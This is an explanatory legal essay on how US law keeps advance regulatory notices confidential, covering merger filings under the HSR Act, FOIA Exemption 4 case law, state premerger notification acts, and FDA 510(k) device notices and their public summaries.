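# Confidential business information in advance notices to regulators

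## How advance notices work and what the law treats as confidential

An advance notice is a filing that a firm must make to a regulator before starting an activity. The firm must then wait for a set time, called the waiting period, while the regulator decides whether to object. In the simplest version, the firm may go ahead if the regulator does nothing. United States law requires advance notices for large mergers, new chemicals and many medical devices, and a legislature could require them from developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

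Confidentiality rules determine who can read an advance notice. The notice can contain formulas, designs, sales figures and launch plans that a firm's rivals would want. It may also be the best evidence of what the regulator knew when it let the activity begin.

### How a notice differs from a licence

A licence requirement makes an activity unlawful until the regulator approves it, so the firm must wait if the regulator is slow. Under a pure notice system, the activity becomes lawful when the waiting period ends unless the regulator has acted, so a slow regulator may lose the chance to stop the firm from starting.

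The clearest American example is the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act), which covers mergers above certain sizes. Buyer and target both file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. The FTC's guide, which Collins (2026) reprints in *Merger Antitrust Law*, puts the usual wait at 30 days, starting once the form is complete and the fee has arrived. During the wait, an agency can end it early, let it run out, or issue a "second request" for more documents and data. After a second request, the parties cannot close until they have substantially complied and a further period, usually 30 days, has passed. They may then close unless the agency persuades a court to block the deal.

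The other two American notices work more like licences. A device maker files a 510(k) notice to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. According to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) proposed rule *Premarket Notification; Requirement for Redacted Version of Substantially-Equivalent Premarket Notification* (1999), a device without such a showing needs full approval or reclassification. FDA's failure to respond therefore does not clear a device. For new chemicals, Judge Edwards (2024) set out the steps under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. Anyone who intends to make a chemical that is not on the national inventory must file a premanufacture notice, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review. The chemical joins the inventory if EPA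 allows manufacture and production begins.

| Notice | Who files, and with whom | Length of the wait | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger (HSR Act) | Buyer and target, with the FTC and the Department of Justice | 30 days, or 15 for cash tender offers and some bankruptcy sales; longer after a second request | Expiry or early termination; the parties may then close unless a court forbids it |
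| Medical device (510(k)) | The firm that plans to sell the device, with FDA | At least 90 days' notice, and in any case until FDA decides | An FDA finding of substantial equivalence |
| New chemical (TSCA) | The intended manufacturer, with EPA | At least 90 days' notice, with an EPA review | An EPA decision that allows manufacture |

Non-objection is a convenient word for both kinds of ending, the decision that lets an activity proceed and the mere failure to stop it.

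One advantage of notices is that a regulator can handle many of them. By its own count, FDA received 4,656 device notices in fiscal year 1998 and cleared 3,868. It received 57 applications for full premarket approval that year.

### Who reads a filing

A firm addresses its notice to the regulator, but competitors, the public and hostile states are also interested in its contents. The regulator needs the complete file early, written in frank language. Competitors would like the designs, the costs and the launch date. The public, and the journalists and researchers who read such documents on its behalf, mostly want to know what the risks are and whether the regulator took them seriously. A hostile state may want the technology itself and will not feel bound by a court order or a promise not to copy.

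Anyone may request US federal agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which has no good way to distinguish reporters from business rivals or foreign intelligence services. Once a reporter gets a document and publishes it, the others have it too. In the dispute behind the Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in food stamps every year. The paper was investigating fraud, as the legal scholar Varadarajan recounts in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*. Witnesses for the department testified that rival chains would use the same figures in their models for choosing new store sites.

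A confidentiality rule that works for one audience can fail for another. FDA may keep a firm's plan to sell a device confidential for 90 days. That suits a launch date, which loses its value to rivals once the firm announces it, but it is too short for a design that a foreign weapons programme could still use ten years later. Patients lose very little when a regulator blacks out a manufacturing process, but blacking out the test results may remove everything in the file that is useful to them. Even a strict ban on publication doesn't protect a file from espionage. That protection depends on how the regulator stores the file and which of its staff can open it.

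### Trade secrets and confidential business information

A trade secret is generally information that has commercial value because a firm keeps it secret. The term is narrower under FOIA. In its guide to the statute, the Department of Justice traces the narrower definition to a 1983 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Until then, courts had accepted virtually any information that gave a competitive advantage. The D.C. Circuit limited the term to a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a firm uses to make goods and that results from innovation or substantial effort. It also required a direct relationship between the secret and the productive process.

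A drug formula is the standard example of a trade secret. Courts have also protected blueprints of an aircraft that first went into production in 1935. But in a 2001 case about airbags, the D.C. Circuit refused trade secret status to information on an airbag's features and performance, because it concerned the finished product rather than how to make it. The same distinction matters when deciding how to treat test results in a filing.

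Confidential commercial information, the larger class, is commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone outside it and that is privileged or confidential. One example, from FDA's device regulation *Confidentiality of information* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), is a firm's intent to market a device, as long as the firm has told only a small circle of people about it.

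Confidential business information (CBI) is the usual term in chemical regulation, and it is a useful general label for any commercial information in a filing, including trade secrets, that the law allows or requires the regulator to withhold. In a chemical notice, CBI is typically the substance's specific identity. Edwards defines this as the particular molecular identity, which can include structure, composition, raw materials and manufacturing process.

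The term "commercial" also has limits. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit considered a request for records on the government's purchases of pentobarbital, a drug used in executions. The Bureau of Prisons had withheld the suppliers' names, arguing that publicity could lose them business. The court held that information must be commercial in itself, and that a fear of public criticism does not make it so. A regulator's own analysis is also not covered, because nobody submitted it. However, according to the Department of Justice, an agency can withhold passages of its own documents that summarise a firm's confidential data or would let a reader work the data out.

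### Exemption 4 after Argus Leader

FOIA requires agencies to release requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. The statute does not define "confidential", and for 45 years most courts relied on a test that the D.C. Circuit devised in 1974. Under that test, information was confidential if disclosure would probably impair the government's ability to obtain such information in the future or substantially harm the submitter's competitive position.

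The food stamp case ended that test. At trial the newspaper called no fact witnesses and did not dispute that grocers keep their figures private. It argued only that any competitive harm would fall short of "substantial", and the district court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Gorsuch, writing for six justices, found no harm requirement in the text of the exemption and gave "confidential" its dictionary meaning of "private" or "secret". Information now qualifies as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The first condition is necessary. The Court did not decide whether the second is also necessary, because the grocers had met both.

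That open question gives regulators some leverage. Several district courts have since held that a firm cannot claim confidentiality for information the agency said beforehand it would publish, and Department of Justice guidance endorses that view. But the agency's announcement has to be specific. After two fatal crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, later recertified it, and promised openness about the process. A passengers' group sued for the documents behind the decision and lost. The court found that the FAA's generic promises fell "far short of an explicit representation" that it would release the disputed papers, as quoted in FOIA Advisor's digest *Court opinion issued June 30 2022* (the ruling dates from 2023).

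Harm has become relevant again through a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which lets an agency withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Courts disagree about what that interest is. The Second Circuit (2022), in a suit over redacted FDA records, identified it as the submitter's commercial or financial interests, so the agency must show foreseeable harm to them. A district court in California said the interest is privacy itself, which any disclosure destroys, so on that reading the requirement adds almost nothing.

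In *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (Judge Larsen, 2026), the Sixth Circuit applied the stricter reading to papers that a federal power company had withheld at the request of a law firm and an insurer. The court let the agency withhold the law firm's advice and client lists. It also protected the terms of an insurance policy, even though the policy had lapsed and the insurer appeared to have no real competitor, because the terms would reveal how the insurer prices risk and make it cheaper for a newcomer to enter the market. But the court rejected the withholding of emails about scheduling meetings and naming an industry group, because nobody had explained how their release could hurt the firm. Under the harm requirement, then, agencies can still withhold most commercially useful material, but not trivial material. LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety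 and Inspection Service* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a district court also found foreseeable competitive harm, and upheld the withholding of parts of an accounting method and a production plan that Tyson Foods had submitted to get a climate-friendly label approved for its beef.

Exemption 4 only relieves an agency of the duty to disclose. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids disclosure, "to any extent not authorized by law", of information about a firm's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, apparatus, income and much else. Before 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that this ban reached at least as far as Exemption 4, so an agency had to withhold anything the exemption allowed it to withhold. Argus Leader widened the exemption but did not change the Act, so the two may no longer cover the same information. The Ninth Circuit declined to settle the question in 2022.

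The Trade Secrets Act's ban on disclosure also fits awkwardly with FOIA's harm requirement. FOIA drops that requirement where another law prohibits disclosure, so a broad enough reading of the Act would eliminate it for the information the Act covers. The Second and Sixth Circuits still looked for harm. The ban doesn't apply to disclosures "authorized by law", so drafters of a notice law can lift it by providing for publication in the statute or a valid regulation. Without such a provision, an official who discloses too much risks prosecution, while one who withholds too much exposes the agency to a lawsuit, so officials will likely err toward withholding.

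### Secrecy and the unexplained non-objection

Firms have good reasons to want their filings kept private, and regulators share some of them. The Supreme Court stressed candour, reasoning that private parties cooperate more readily if they can trust the government with proprietary information. Candour matters even though these notices are compulsory, because firms must provide only what the form requires. In its guide, the FTC invites merging firms to add material voluntarily, notes that this may speed up the review, and extends the same confidentiality to it. A firm that expected publication would have a strong incentive to file the minimum, worded as guardedly as possible, and the regulator would have less information to decide with.

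Confidentiality also protects investment in research. If notices revealed new formulas to competitors, the firms that spend the most on research would lose the most by complying, and some would do less of it. Another reason is security, since some products could be used to cause harm. Disclosure is also very hard to undo, whereas a regulator that withholds too much can release the information later. In a 1993 Oregon case, an agency mistakenly released a secret chemical formula in response to a FOIA request, and it took a court injunction to stop the recipient from passing it on.

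Confidentiality can conflict with the public's interest in checking the regulator. Varadarajan argues that companies' submissions can inform people about serious health and safety risks and about whether agencies are doing their job, and that the Argus Leader test defers too much to each firm's habits of secrecy. She cites Justice Breyer, who dissented in part and feared that the public would lose information through "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". Some evidence supports this worry. In the Tennessee case, the law firm dropped its objection to releasing certain documents once the agency had to justify each withholding in court. FDA reported in 1999 that when it asked device firms what to redact before a release, many gave no reasons or never replied. Neither example shows how common excessive claims are, and a firm that fails to answer a letter within five working days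 may still have a real secret.

Notices are harder for the public to scrutinise than licences. The passengers' group that sued the FAA could not see the file, but it had a formal decision to criticise. When a waiting period runs out, there may be no statement of reasons and no public file. An outsider who sees the merger close or the product appear cannot tell whether the staff studied the notice closely and found nothing wrong or never finished reading it. Mistaken objections will also tend to come to light more often than mistaken non-objections, because a firm knows its own file and has a strong motive to fight, whereas the people at risk from a mistaken non-objection may not know that anyone filed a notice.

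American law treats the confidentiality of advance notices differently in each field. Merger filings stay secret as a whole, medical device clearances come with a published summary, and chemical makers claim secrecy item by item. Deciding what to disclose is hardest when the same part of a filing contains both the valuable secret and the evidence of risk, as when a toxicity study identifies the secret molecule.

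## Merger notices, where the whole filing is secret

The simplest default a legislature can choose is to keep the entire filing secret. The firm then does not have to claim or justify confidentiality, and the regulator does not have to separate trade secrets from harmless facts. American merger law has worked this way since 1976.

### What section 7A(h) covers

The HSR Act added section 7A to the Clayton Act, the main federal merger statute. Subsection (h) exempts whatever a firm files under section 7A from FOIA and bars the agencies from making it public "except as may be relevant to any administrative or judicial action or proceeding". The agencies may still disclose filings to Congress and its committees. ProPublica's *15 USC 18a(h)* reprints the subsection as part of a project on the laws that agencies cite when they refuse FOIA requests.

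The rule protects information because of how the agency got it, whatever its content. It covers the form, the documents attached to it and the much larger set of documents a firm hands over after a second request. An old press release in that set gets the same protection as a pricing model, so disputes about Exemption 4 or foreseeable harm rarely arise. The ban on disclosure has no end date and continues after the deal has closed or collapsed.

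According to the Fifth Circuit's *Mattox v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985), the Senate's bill would have let anyone request merger filings under FOIA, but House and Senate negotiators chose the House's version instead. Representative Rodino, a sponsor of the Act, told the House that nobody could force the agencies to release the data and that they could not release it voluntarily.

Under the exception for proceedings, a filing can become evidence when an agency sues to block a merger. The statute does not require the agency to warn the firm, but the FTC (1980), with the agreement of the Department of Justice (DOJ), added a warning in its Formal Interpretation No. 10. Staff must give the filer ten days' notice, whenever possible, before they put its material on the public record. An earlier promise of notice covered only firms that were not parties to the case, and the new policy covers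 parties as well. If ten days is too long, as when the agency needs an emergency order, staff give what notice they can. They also tell the court where the material came from and ask the judge to receive it privately until the firm has had time to seek a protective order.

The scope of the exception is less clear. In 1984 Chrysler wanted to comment on a proposed FTC settlement over a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota, and asked for the agency's materials. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985), the commissioners suggested by three votes to two that section 7A(h) did not bar disclosure to Chrysler, because a settlement is a proceeding, but indicated that a different statute did.

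In practice, documents become public under the exception mainly when an agency has challenged a merger. If the agency lets a merger through, there is usually no proceeding in which they could be disclosed. Outsiders can therefore check many of the government's objections against evidence, but very few of its decisions to let a merger through.

Congress is the only outside body that can ask to see the file on an unchallenged merger, and Section 7A(h) sets no conditions on that access. The Fifth Circuit guessed that Congress wrote this exception into the statute because the FTC was then in court over whether an older law let it give trade secrets to Congress. But a committee will ask only if it knows and cares about a merger, and regulators are notified of about 2,000 deals each year.

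### State attorneys general count as the public

American states can sue under federal law to stop a merger, so the filings would be useful to their attorneys general. Two appeals courts ruled in 1985 that the attorneys general could not have them.

In March 1984 two oil companies, Chevron and Gulf, notified the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) of their merger. The attorney general of Texas was worried about petrol sales in some West Texas towns and asked the FTC for the filing and for staff analyses. He promised to keep the filing confidential except as law enforcement required. He also hoped for help from the FTC's petroleum section, which had put more than seventy professionals on the merger. The FTC refused. Its general counsel had sometimes given filings to states in confidence, but the commissioners, formally considering the question for the first time, decided by a divided vote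 that the law forbade this. DOJ said it had never shared filings with states.

Texas argued that giving a document to another law enforcement office under a promise of secrecy does not make it "public". Courts had read similar words in the FTC Act that way, and Congress had endorsed that reading in 1980. The Fifth Circuit disagreed. It took the list of exceptions in section 7A(h) as a sign that the ban was otherwise meant to be universal. The judges also thought the two statutes had different purposes. Congress had created the FTC partly to publish what it found out about business, whereas the HSR Act does not authorise the agencies to publish any of the information they collect. The judges considered the HSR Act ambiguous at most, and deferred to the agencies' reading of it.

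Connecticut, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island brought the other case, over Texaco's $10.1 billion purchase of Getty Oil. They won in the District of Connecticut (*Lieberman v. FTC*, 1984) but lost on appeal. The Second Circuit called the question difficult and declined to defer to the FTC, because two agencies administer the statute and might disagree. It reached the same result through a different argument, that if "public" left out state officials, it would also leave out members of Congress, making the express exception for Congress unnecessary. The court also noted that Congress had designed a short waiting period with two federal reviewers, and doubted that Congress wanted the staffs of fifty state attorneys general to act as "oversight committees" for federal decisions.

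By the time of the appeal, the four states wanted only the FTC staff's memoranda about the merger. The court saw no difference between the memoranda and the filing itself, so secrecy also covered the regulator's own analysis of the filing. That analysis is what an outsider would most need to judge a regulator's decision not to object.

State attorneys general had a stronger case for access than other outsiders because they have legal staff, the power to sue and experience keeping investigations confidential. But the Fifth Circuit noted that Texas wanted the papers "with an eye toward a possible attack" on a merger that the FTC had tentatively approved, and treated this as an example of the problem Congress may have wanted to avoid. The timing was also awkward, since, as *Antitrust Review of Mergers by State Attorneys General* points out, the states lost access in the same decade that the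 federal government was letting far more mergers through.

### Waivers and the new state notice laws

A firm can consent to disclosure of its own filing, and the states' first workaround relied on this. According to *State antitrust merger enforcement*, the attorneys general drew up a voluntary compact that encouraged merging firms to send them copies. FindLaw's *Hot Topics in Antitrust Review of Transactions* says that under the compact, a state that received the papers was supposed to keep them confidential, ask for no more documents than the federal second request had, and respect the federal waiting period. In at least some deals, states took the papers but ignored these limits.

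One weakness of waivers as a check on the regulator is that the firm decides whether to grant them. A firm may still sign, because a state that is refused a copy of the filing can open its own investigation and demand documents. But firms will be most reluctant to sign in the cases where a second reader would be most useful.

Since 2025 three states have used a model law, the Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act, instead of relying on consent. The act leaves section 7A(h) unchanged, so the FTC still may not give a filing to Colorado, but Colorado now requires the merging company to send one. Morgan Lewis' *Mini-HSR Acts Take Effect in Washington and Colorado* (2025) gives the starting dates as July 27, 2025 for Washington and August 6, 2025 for Colorado. California's governor signed a similar act, SB 25, in February 2026, and it applies to filings from January 1, 2027. FastDemocracy's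 *Uniform Antitrust Pre-merger Notification Act* (2026) reports that Indiana's Senate passed a version in January 2026.

A firm that has to file federally must also file with the state if it has its headquarters there or enough sales there of the goods or services involved. National Law Review's *The Golden State Goes HSR* puts California's current sales threshold at about $26.78 million a year. Firms based in California must send the attached documents with the form. Other firms send only the form, then have seven days to produce the documents if the attorney general asks. Late filers risk penalties of up to $25,000 a day in California and $10,000 a day in Washington and Colorado. Willkie's *Update on Washington's and Colorado's New Mini-HSR Requirements* (2025) notes that those two states' laws add no waiting period. California's law doesn't add one either, so in all three states a firm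 may close its deal before the state has read anything.

The states copied the federal secrecy along with the form, and spelled out one part of it more fully. Covington's *Washington and Colorado Are the First States to Enact the Uniform Premerger* (2025) explains that the attorneys general of those two states may not disclose even that a filing or a transaction exists. The filings are exempt from state records laws. An attorney general may share them with the federal agencies, and with other states only if those states have a similar law with protections at least as strong. California also gives the firm at least five business days' notice before sending its papers to another state, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act*.

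The California Legislature's *SB 25* also includes findings on the interest it protects and why that interest needs protection, because the state constitution requires them in any statute that limits access to official papers. Section 7A(h) gives no reason for its ban on disclosure, which is partly why two courts had to infer one from floor speeches.

Mondaq's *California's “Mini-HSR” Antitrust Filing Arrives In 2027* reports that, despite the new laws, enforcers still typically ask merging firms for waivers. A state that holds its own copy can read the filing, but section 7A(h) still binds federal staff when they discuss it.

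More officials can now read merger filings, and some are willing to disagree with federal regulators. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that California could seek to break up a supermarket merger that the FTC had already reviewed and settled, as *Role of State Attorneys General and Other Federal Regulatory Agencies* recounts. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* describes states acting on their own to oppose Nexstar's purchase of the rival broadcaster Tegna and Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. By October the states had settled the Paramount case, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*. California's notice law was not yet in force, so these cases provide little evidence of how much early copies of filings help. The state laws give the public no additional access to the filings.

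### The case for blanket secrecy

Senator Hruska, who proposed the text that became section 7A(h), said it would keep firms from being harmed by submitting confidential information about a planned merger. Merger files contain forecasts, customer lists and frank memos about competitors, which a rival could use and which firms would not ordinarily hand over unless compelled. In some deals, even the existence of the talks is sensitive. Steren and Wagner, two lawyers who advise health care companies, report that clients often ask whether they can keep the filing itself from the public, because they want to control when news of the deal gets out.

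Speed is another reason. The Fifth Circuit supposed that Congress feared slower and less complete filings if firms expected disclosure. The agencies also save time. They received 3,851 filings in fiscal year 2025 and had 30 days to review most of them, so a week spent arguing over redactions would leave only about three weeks to examine the merger. Keeping the whole filing secret takes almost no work to administer, and no official has to predict which details will matter to a competitor.

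These reasons are strongest before a deal closes, but section 7A(h) protects a filing permanently. The courts' other reason, keeping merger control federal, is unrelated to trade secrets and is weaker now that states collect their own filings.

Secrecy also does not guarantee candour. In January 2025 DOJ sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it altered and withheld documents in its merger filings and sometimes failed to file at all. The case is still pending. The home health provider Amedisys agreed to a $1.1 million penalty after DOJ accused it of falsely certifying that its answers were complete. Both firms had the full protection of section 7A(h). These two cases suggest that a regulator still needs penalties and a way to catch omissions, though firms might hide more if they expected publication.

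### What the public learns about an unchallenged merger

Outsiders get some information about mergers that the agencies let through, chiefly from early termination notices, annual statistics and the occasional closing statement.

When the agencies end the waiting period early at a firm's request, the HSR Act requires them to promptly publish an early termination notice in the Federal Register, stating that neither agency intends to act during the period. The FTC also posts these notices online. Each notice identifies the parties and the date but gives no reasons, and the agencies can still sue later. If the waiting period runs out, the agencies publish nothing.

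Firms that ask for early termination thus accept publicity about the deal in exchange for a faster closing. Many are happy to, no doubt partly because they have already announced the merger. The figures below come from the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, whose years run from October to September.

| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Second requests | Early terminations requested | Early terminations granted |
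|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,832 | 54 | 1,374 | 1,102 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 1,133 | 861 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 2,124 | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1,345 | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 780 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 858 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 911 | 265 |

In 2016, about three in five reported deals ended with a public notice of early termination. These notices were the public's best list of unchallenged mergers, but the agencies issued them only when they let a deal proceed early. The agencies suspended early termination in February 2021, and the notices almost disappeared for the next few years. Early termination returned in February 2025, and that fiscal year produced 265 notices, about one for every eight reported deals. The title of American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are Almost Back* somewhat overstates the recovery, although the full-year figure understates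 the current rate because the fiscal year began four months before early termination returned.

According to the annual report, few mergers get a close look. Of the 2,006 transactions reported in fiscal 2025, the agencies had the authority to issue a second request in 1,944. One of the agencies opened an initial investigation in 189 of these (9.7%), and they issued 41 second requests (2.1%). They counted 18 enforcement actions: five lawsuits, five negotiated settlements, four deals that the parties dropped and four that they restructured after DOJ raised concerns. Two of the 18 involved mergers not reported under the HSR Act.

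The FTC had announced 32 actions for fiscal 2024, on almost the same number of filings. The fall could mean that fewer harmful mergers were filed, that the agencies became more lenient, or that the year was quiet by chance. Outsiders cannot tell which from the totals. The statistics sort mergers by size, among other things, but do not show which deals staff looked at and then allowed to proceed.

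The closest an agency comes to an explanation is a closing statement, which gives its reasons for ending an investigation without acting. Akin's *Agency Time Report* (2026) found only two closing statements in 2025, whereas the agencies had issued second requests in an average of more than 52 deals a year between fiscal 2021 and 2024. Mondaq's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement* tracked the long investigations that ended in the third quarter of 2025 and found that the most common outcome was no agency statement. It had to identify the unannounced endings from public sources other than the agencies. The European Commission, by contrast, publishes a decision when it clears a merger.

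### Studying unchallenged mergers from the outside

Economists can still ask whether the agencies let through mergers they should have stopped. The usual method is a merger retrospective, which compares a market before and after a deal. Because the filings are secret, researchers have to start from other data.

In *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, Ashenfelter and Hosken (2010) chose five mergers of consumer goods makers that the agencies had allowed and that looked borderline from the public record. The products included motor oil, breakfast cereal and pancake syrup. They used shop scanner data to compare the prices of the merged firms' brands with those of other products over the same period. Prices rose after four of the five mergers, typically by 3% to 7%.

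That is decent evidence that the agencies were too lenient at the margin, though the five deals were picked because they were doubtful and do not represent the thousands of others. It is weaker evidence about the review itself, because the scanner data cannot show whether staff predicted the price rise but expected to lose in court, believed a promise of lower costs that never materialised, or missed the problem. Each would call for a different remedy, and the evidence that could tell them apart is in the filing and the staff memoranda.

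In December 2000 Congress raised the dollar threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million, which exempted a large class of deals. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared these deals with bigger ones that firms still had to report. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. The bigger deals showed no similar change. Apparently the notice requirement had deterred firms from some mergers.

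Wollmann used a commercial database of deals together with the agencies' published counts, and treated two firms as competitors if they had the same industry code. This measure is crude, because two cement plants a thousand miles apart share a code but do not compete, while firms with different codes sometimes do. An HSR filing would often show whether two firms compete, because firms must attach their own analyses of competition in the market. However, opening the files would have helped only with the comparison group. The exempt deals generated no filings, so their information is missing because of the threshold, not confidentiality.

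Intent is even harder to establish from outside. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed drug projects through a commercial database and found that buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with one of their own. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample served to shut down a future competitor. These deals were unusually common just below the HSR threshold, which looks like deliberate avoidance. But a buyer may also abandon a drug because it doesn't work, and the researchers had to infer the motive from patterns across many projects. For a single deal, the direct evidence would be what the buyer's executives wrote before the purchase. If the deal is above the threshold, the agencies receive those documents but researchers cannot see them; otherwise the documents stay with the company.

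## Medical device notices, where a summary follows clearance

FDA keeps much of a 510(k) notice private while it decides whether to clear the device. After clearance, the public gets either a summary of the case for the device or the right to ask the manufacturer for a redacted copy of the filing. The public can therefore learn more about a newly cleared device than about a merger that the antitrust agencies allowed to proceed.

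### When the notice itself is secret

Under section 807.95 of FDA's regulations (eCFR), FDA will disclose whether a notice exists unless the device is not yet on sale and the firm has both kept its plan to sell it private and asked for confidentiality. The plan is no longer private once the firm reveals it to scientists, market analysts, exporters or almost anyone else. The firm may still tell its own staff, its paid consultants, and law or advertising firms that have agreed to suitable safeguards.

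A firm that wants secrecy must certify that:

- it considers its plan to market the device confidential commercial information;
- neither it nor, to the best of its knowledge, anyone else has disclosed the plan outside the permitted circle;
- it will tell FDA immediately if it does disclose the plan;
- it has taken precautions to keep the plan confidential;
- it understands that federal law prohibits false statements to the government.

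FDA must also agree that the plan is confidential. Like the Argus Leader test, the certifications mostly concern the firm's conduct rather than the harm a leak would cause.

If FDA agrees, it keeps the notice's existence secret for 90 days after receiving it. Reviews often take longer. *Premarket Notification (510(k)) and De Novo Requests* (Rosecrans and Norden, 2022) gives an average of 142 days for fiscal year 2020, about 65 of which FDA spent waiting for the firm. However, if FDA asks in writing for more information, it keeps the notice secret until 90 days after it has a complete version, so a long review will not usually expose the firm's plans.

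FDA may instead decide that the device belongs in class III, the highest-risk class, and needs full approval or reclassification. FDA then keeps the notice's existence secret unless the firm petitions for reclassification and the rules on petitions allow disclosure.

### What opens after clearance

Once FDA finds a device substantially equivalent to an older one, it has 30 days to make the notice's summary public. By then, FDA must also stop keeping the notice's existence secret, even if the firm met every condition for secrecy.

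The rest of the filing becomes available on request, except for material exempt from disclosure, such as trade secrets. Under a separate rule in section 807.95, unpublished data on safety and effectiveness "shall be available for public disclosure" once the device has its final classification in class I or II, the lower-risk classes. For class III devices, the data generally remain confidential. Most devices that go through the 510(k) process are in class II, so the rule appears to make the test data behind most clearances available to the public.

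FDA's *CDRH Freedom of Information (FOI) Reference Sheet*, however, lists laboratory and clinical data in a 510(k) notice as "Not Releasable", the same label it gives a manufacturer's internal operating procedures. FDA may be treating the data as confidential commercial information, although the sentence in the regulation that makes the data public has no exception for such information. The latest date on the sheet is 1997, so FDA's practice may have changed since.

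The sheet also lists findings of "not substantially equivalent" and withdrawn filings as not releasable. Outsiders can therefore study the devices that FDA cleared but cannot compare them with those it turned down, which makes it hard to tell how strict the standard is. In merger law, by contrast, outsiders can learn most about the deals that an agency challenged.

### The summary and the statement

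Every filer must choose between a 510(k) summary and a 510(k) statement, and FDA will not begin its scientific review without one or the other. The summary is a short account that the firm writes for publication. It must be detailed enough for a reader to understand why the new device counts as equivalent. According to eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, it must contain:

- the firm's name and contact details, and the date;
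- the device's trade name, common name and classification;
- the older device to which the firm claims equivalence, which FDA calls the predicate;
- a description of the new device, including how it works, its design, its materials and its physical properties;
- the intended use, with the conditions and patients it is for, and an explanation of any differences from the older device's stated uses;
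- a comparison of the two devices' technology;
- if the equivalence finding also rests on performance data, a "brief discussion" of the laboratory and clinical tests and the conclusions the firm draws from them.

The discussion of clinical tests must cover adverse effects and complications and, where applicable, describe the people tested. FDA can demand further information, but its *Content of a 510(k)* tells firms to leave out raw data, trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

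FindLaw's *Content and format of a 510(k) statement* gives the wording of the statement, a signed promise by the firm to answer any request within 30 days if FDA clears the device. Requests must be in writing and go to a person whose name FDA publishes. The firm must send a copy of the whole filing, including any adverse safety findings, with patient identifiers, trade secrets and confidential commercial information removed. According to FDA, the firm may not charge for the copy, and breaking the promise is a prohibited act that FDA can punish.

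In principle, the statement gives an outsider much more information than a summary, since it covers the entire filing. But nothing appears online, so each reader has to write to the manufacturer, which decides what to black out and learns who is interested. A summary contains less, but a patient or surgeon can read it immediately without asking anyone.

A firm that chooses the statement doesn't have to write a public account of the device, and it may never be asked for the file. But its obligation to provide the file on request has no end date, and it cannot switch to a summary after clearance. For these reasons, Rosecrans and Norden, who advise device companies, tell firms that the summary is "the way to go." If most firms take that advice, the public will usually get the summary instead of the longer file.

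### Getting the full file from FDA

Anyone can also request the filing from FDA under FOIA, whichever option the firm chose. The request can cover more than the original notice. FDA explained in its 1999 proposal on redacted filings that a cleared device's file includes amendments, correspondence with the agency and notes of telephone calls, all open unless an exemption applies. According to FDA's reference sheet, its FOI staff can also release reviewers' notes. In merger law, by contrast, the *Lieberman* decision kept the agency staff's memoranda confidential along with the filings.

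When someone requests a device notice, FDA normally marks up the records for redaction, then sends them to the manufacturer with a copy of the request. The manufacturer can object to the release of particular pages, paragraphs or lines. In *CDRH FOIA*, FDA asks for a detailed written explanation of how release would hurt the firm's competitive position, and warns that a general claim of confidentiality is unlikely to succeed. If the firm doesn't reply, FDA makes the redactions alone. In 1999 it was doing so for 35% of requested device notices, because it could not find the owner or got no answer. FDA posts the released files in its public database, so later readers don't have to request them again.

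FDA's *How to Make a FOIA Request* says a 510(k) file usually takes about 18 to 24 months to arrive, by which time doctors may have been using the device for two years. Thompson (2023), in *A Topic-Based Analysis Of FDA Responses To FOIA Requests*, used software to sort 118,000 requests from a ten-year period by topic and found a shorter average wait of nine months for 510(k) notices, against roughly 45 days for requests of all kinds. Of the 510(k) requests, 73% succeeded. Thompson suggested that FDA had either become much slower or wanted to discourage requests. An email that appears in MuckRock's *Allegations of Regulatory Misconduct* supports the first explanation. In it, FDA told someone whose request dated from 2023 that about 374 others were ahead in the queue, and gave the same estimate of 18 to 24 months.

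FDA's 1999 proposal would have removed most of this delay. Every firm with a newly cleared device would have had 30 days to supply a redacted copy of its notice, which FDA would then have put online. FDA argued that the firm knows best which details are secret, and can identify them most cheaply while the team that wrote the notice is still together. It estimated that redaction would take two hours per filing. But FDA did not plan to check the copies routinely. Except in clearly abusive cases, such as a claim that an entire file was secret, it would have relied on complaints from readers, who would have had to guess what had been redacted. The current rules on confidentiality and on 510(k) statements contain no such requirement.

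### Tracing a chain of clearances

A summary names the older device, so a reader can look up that device's summary, find the device before it, and trace the chain back. Researchers have used these links to study thousands of clearances without seeing any full filings.

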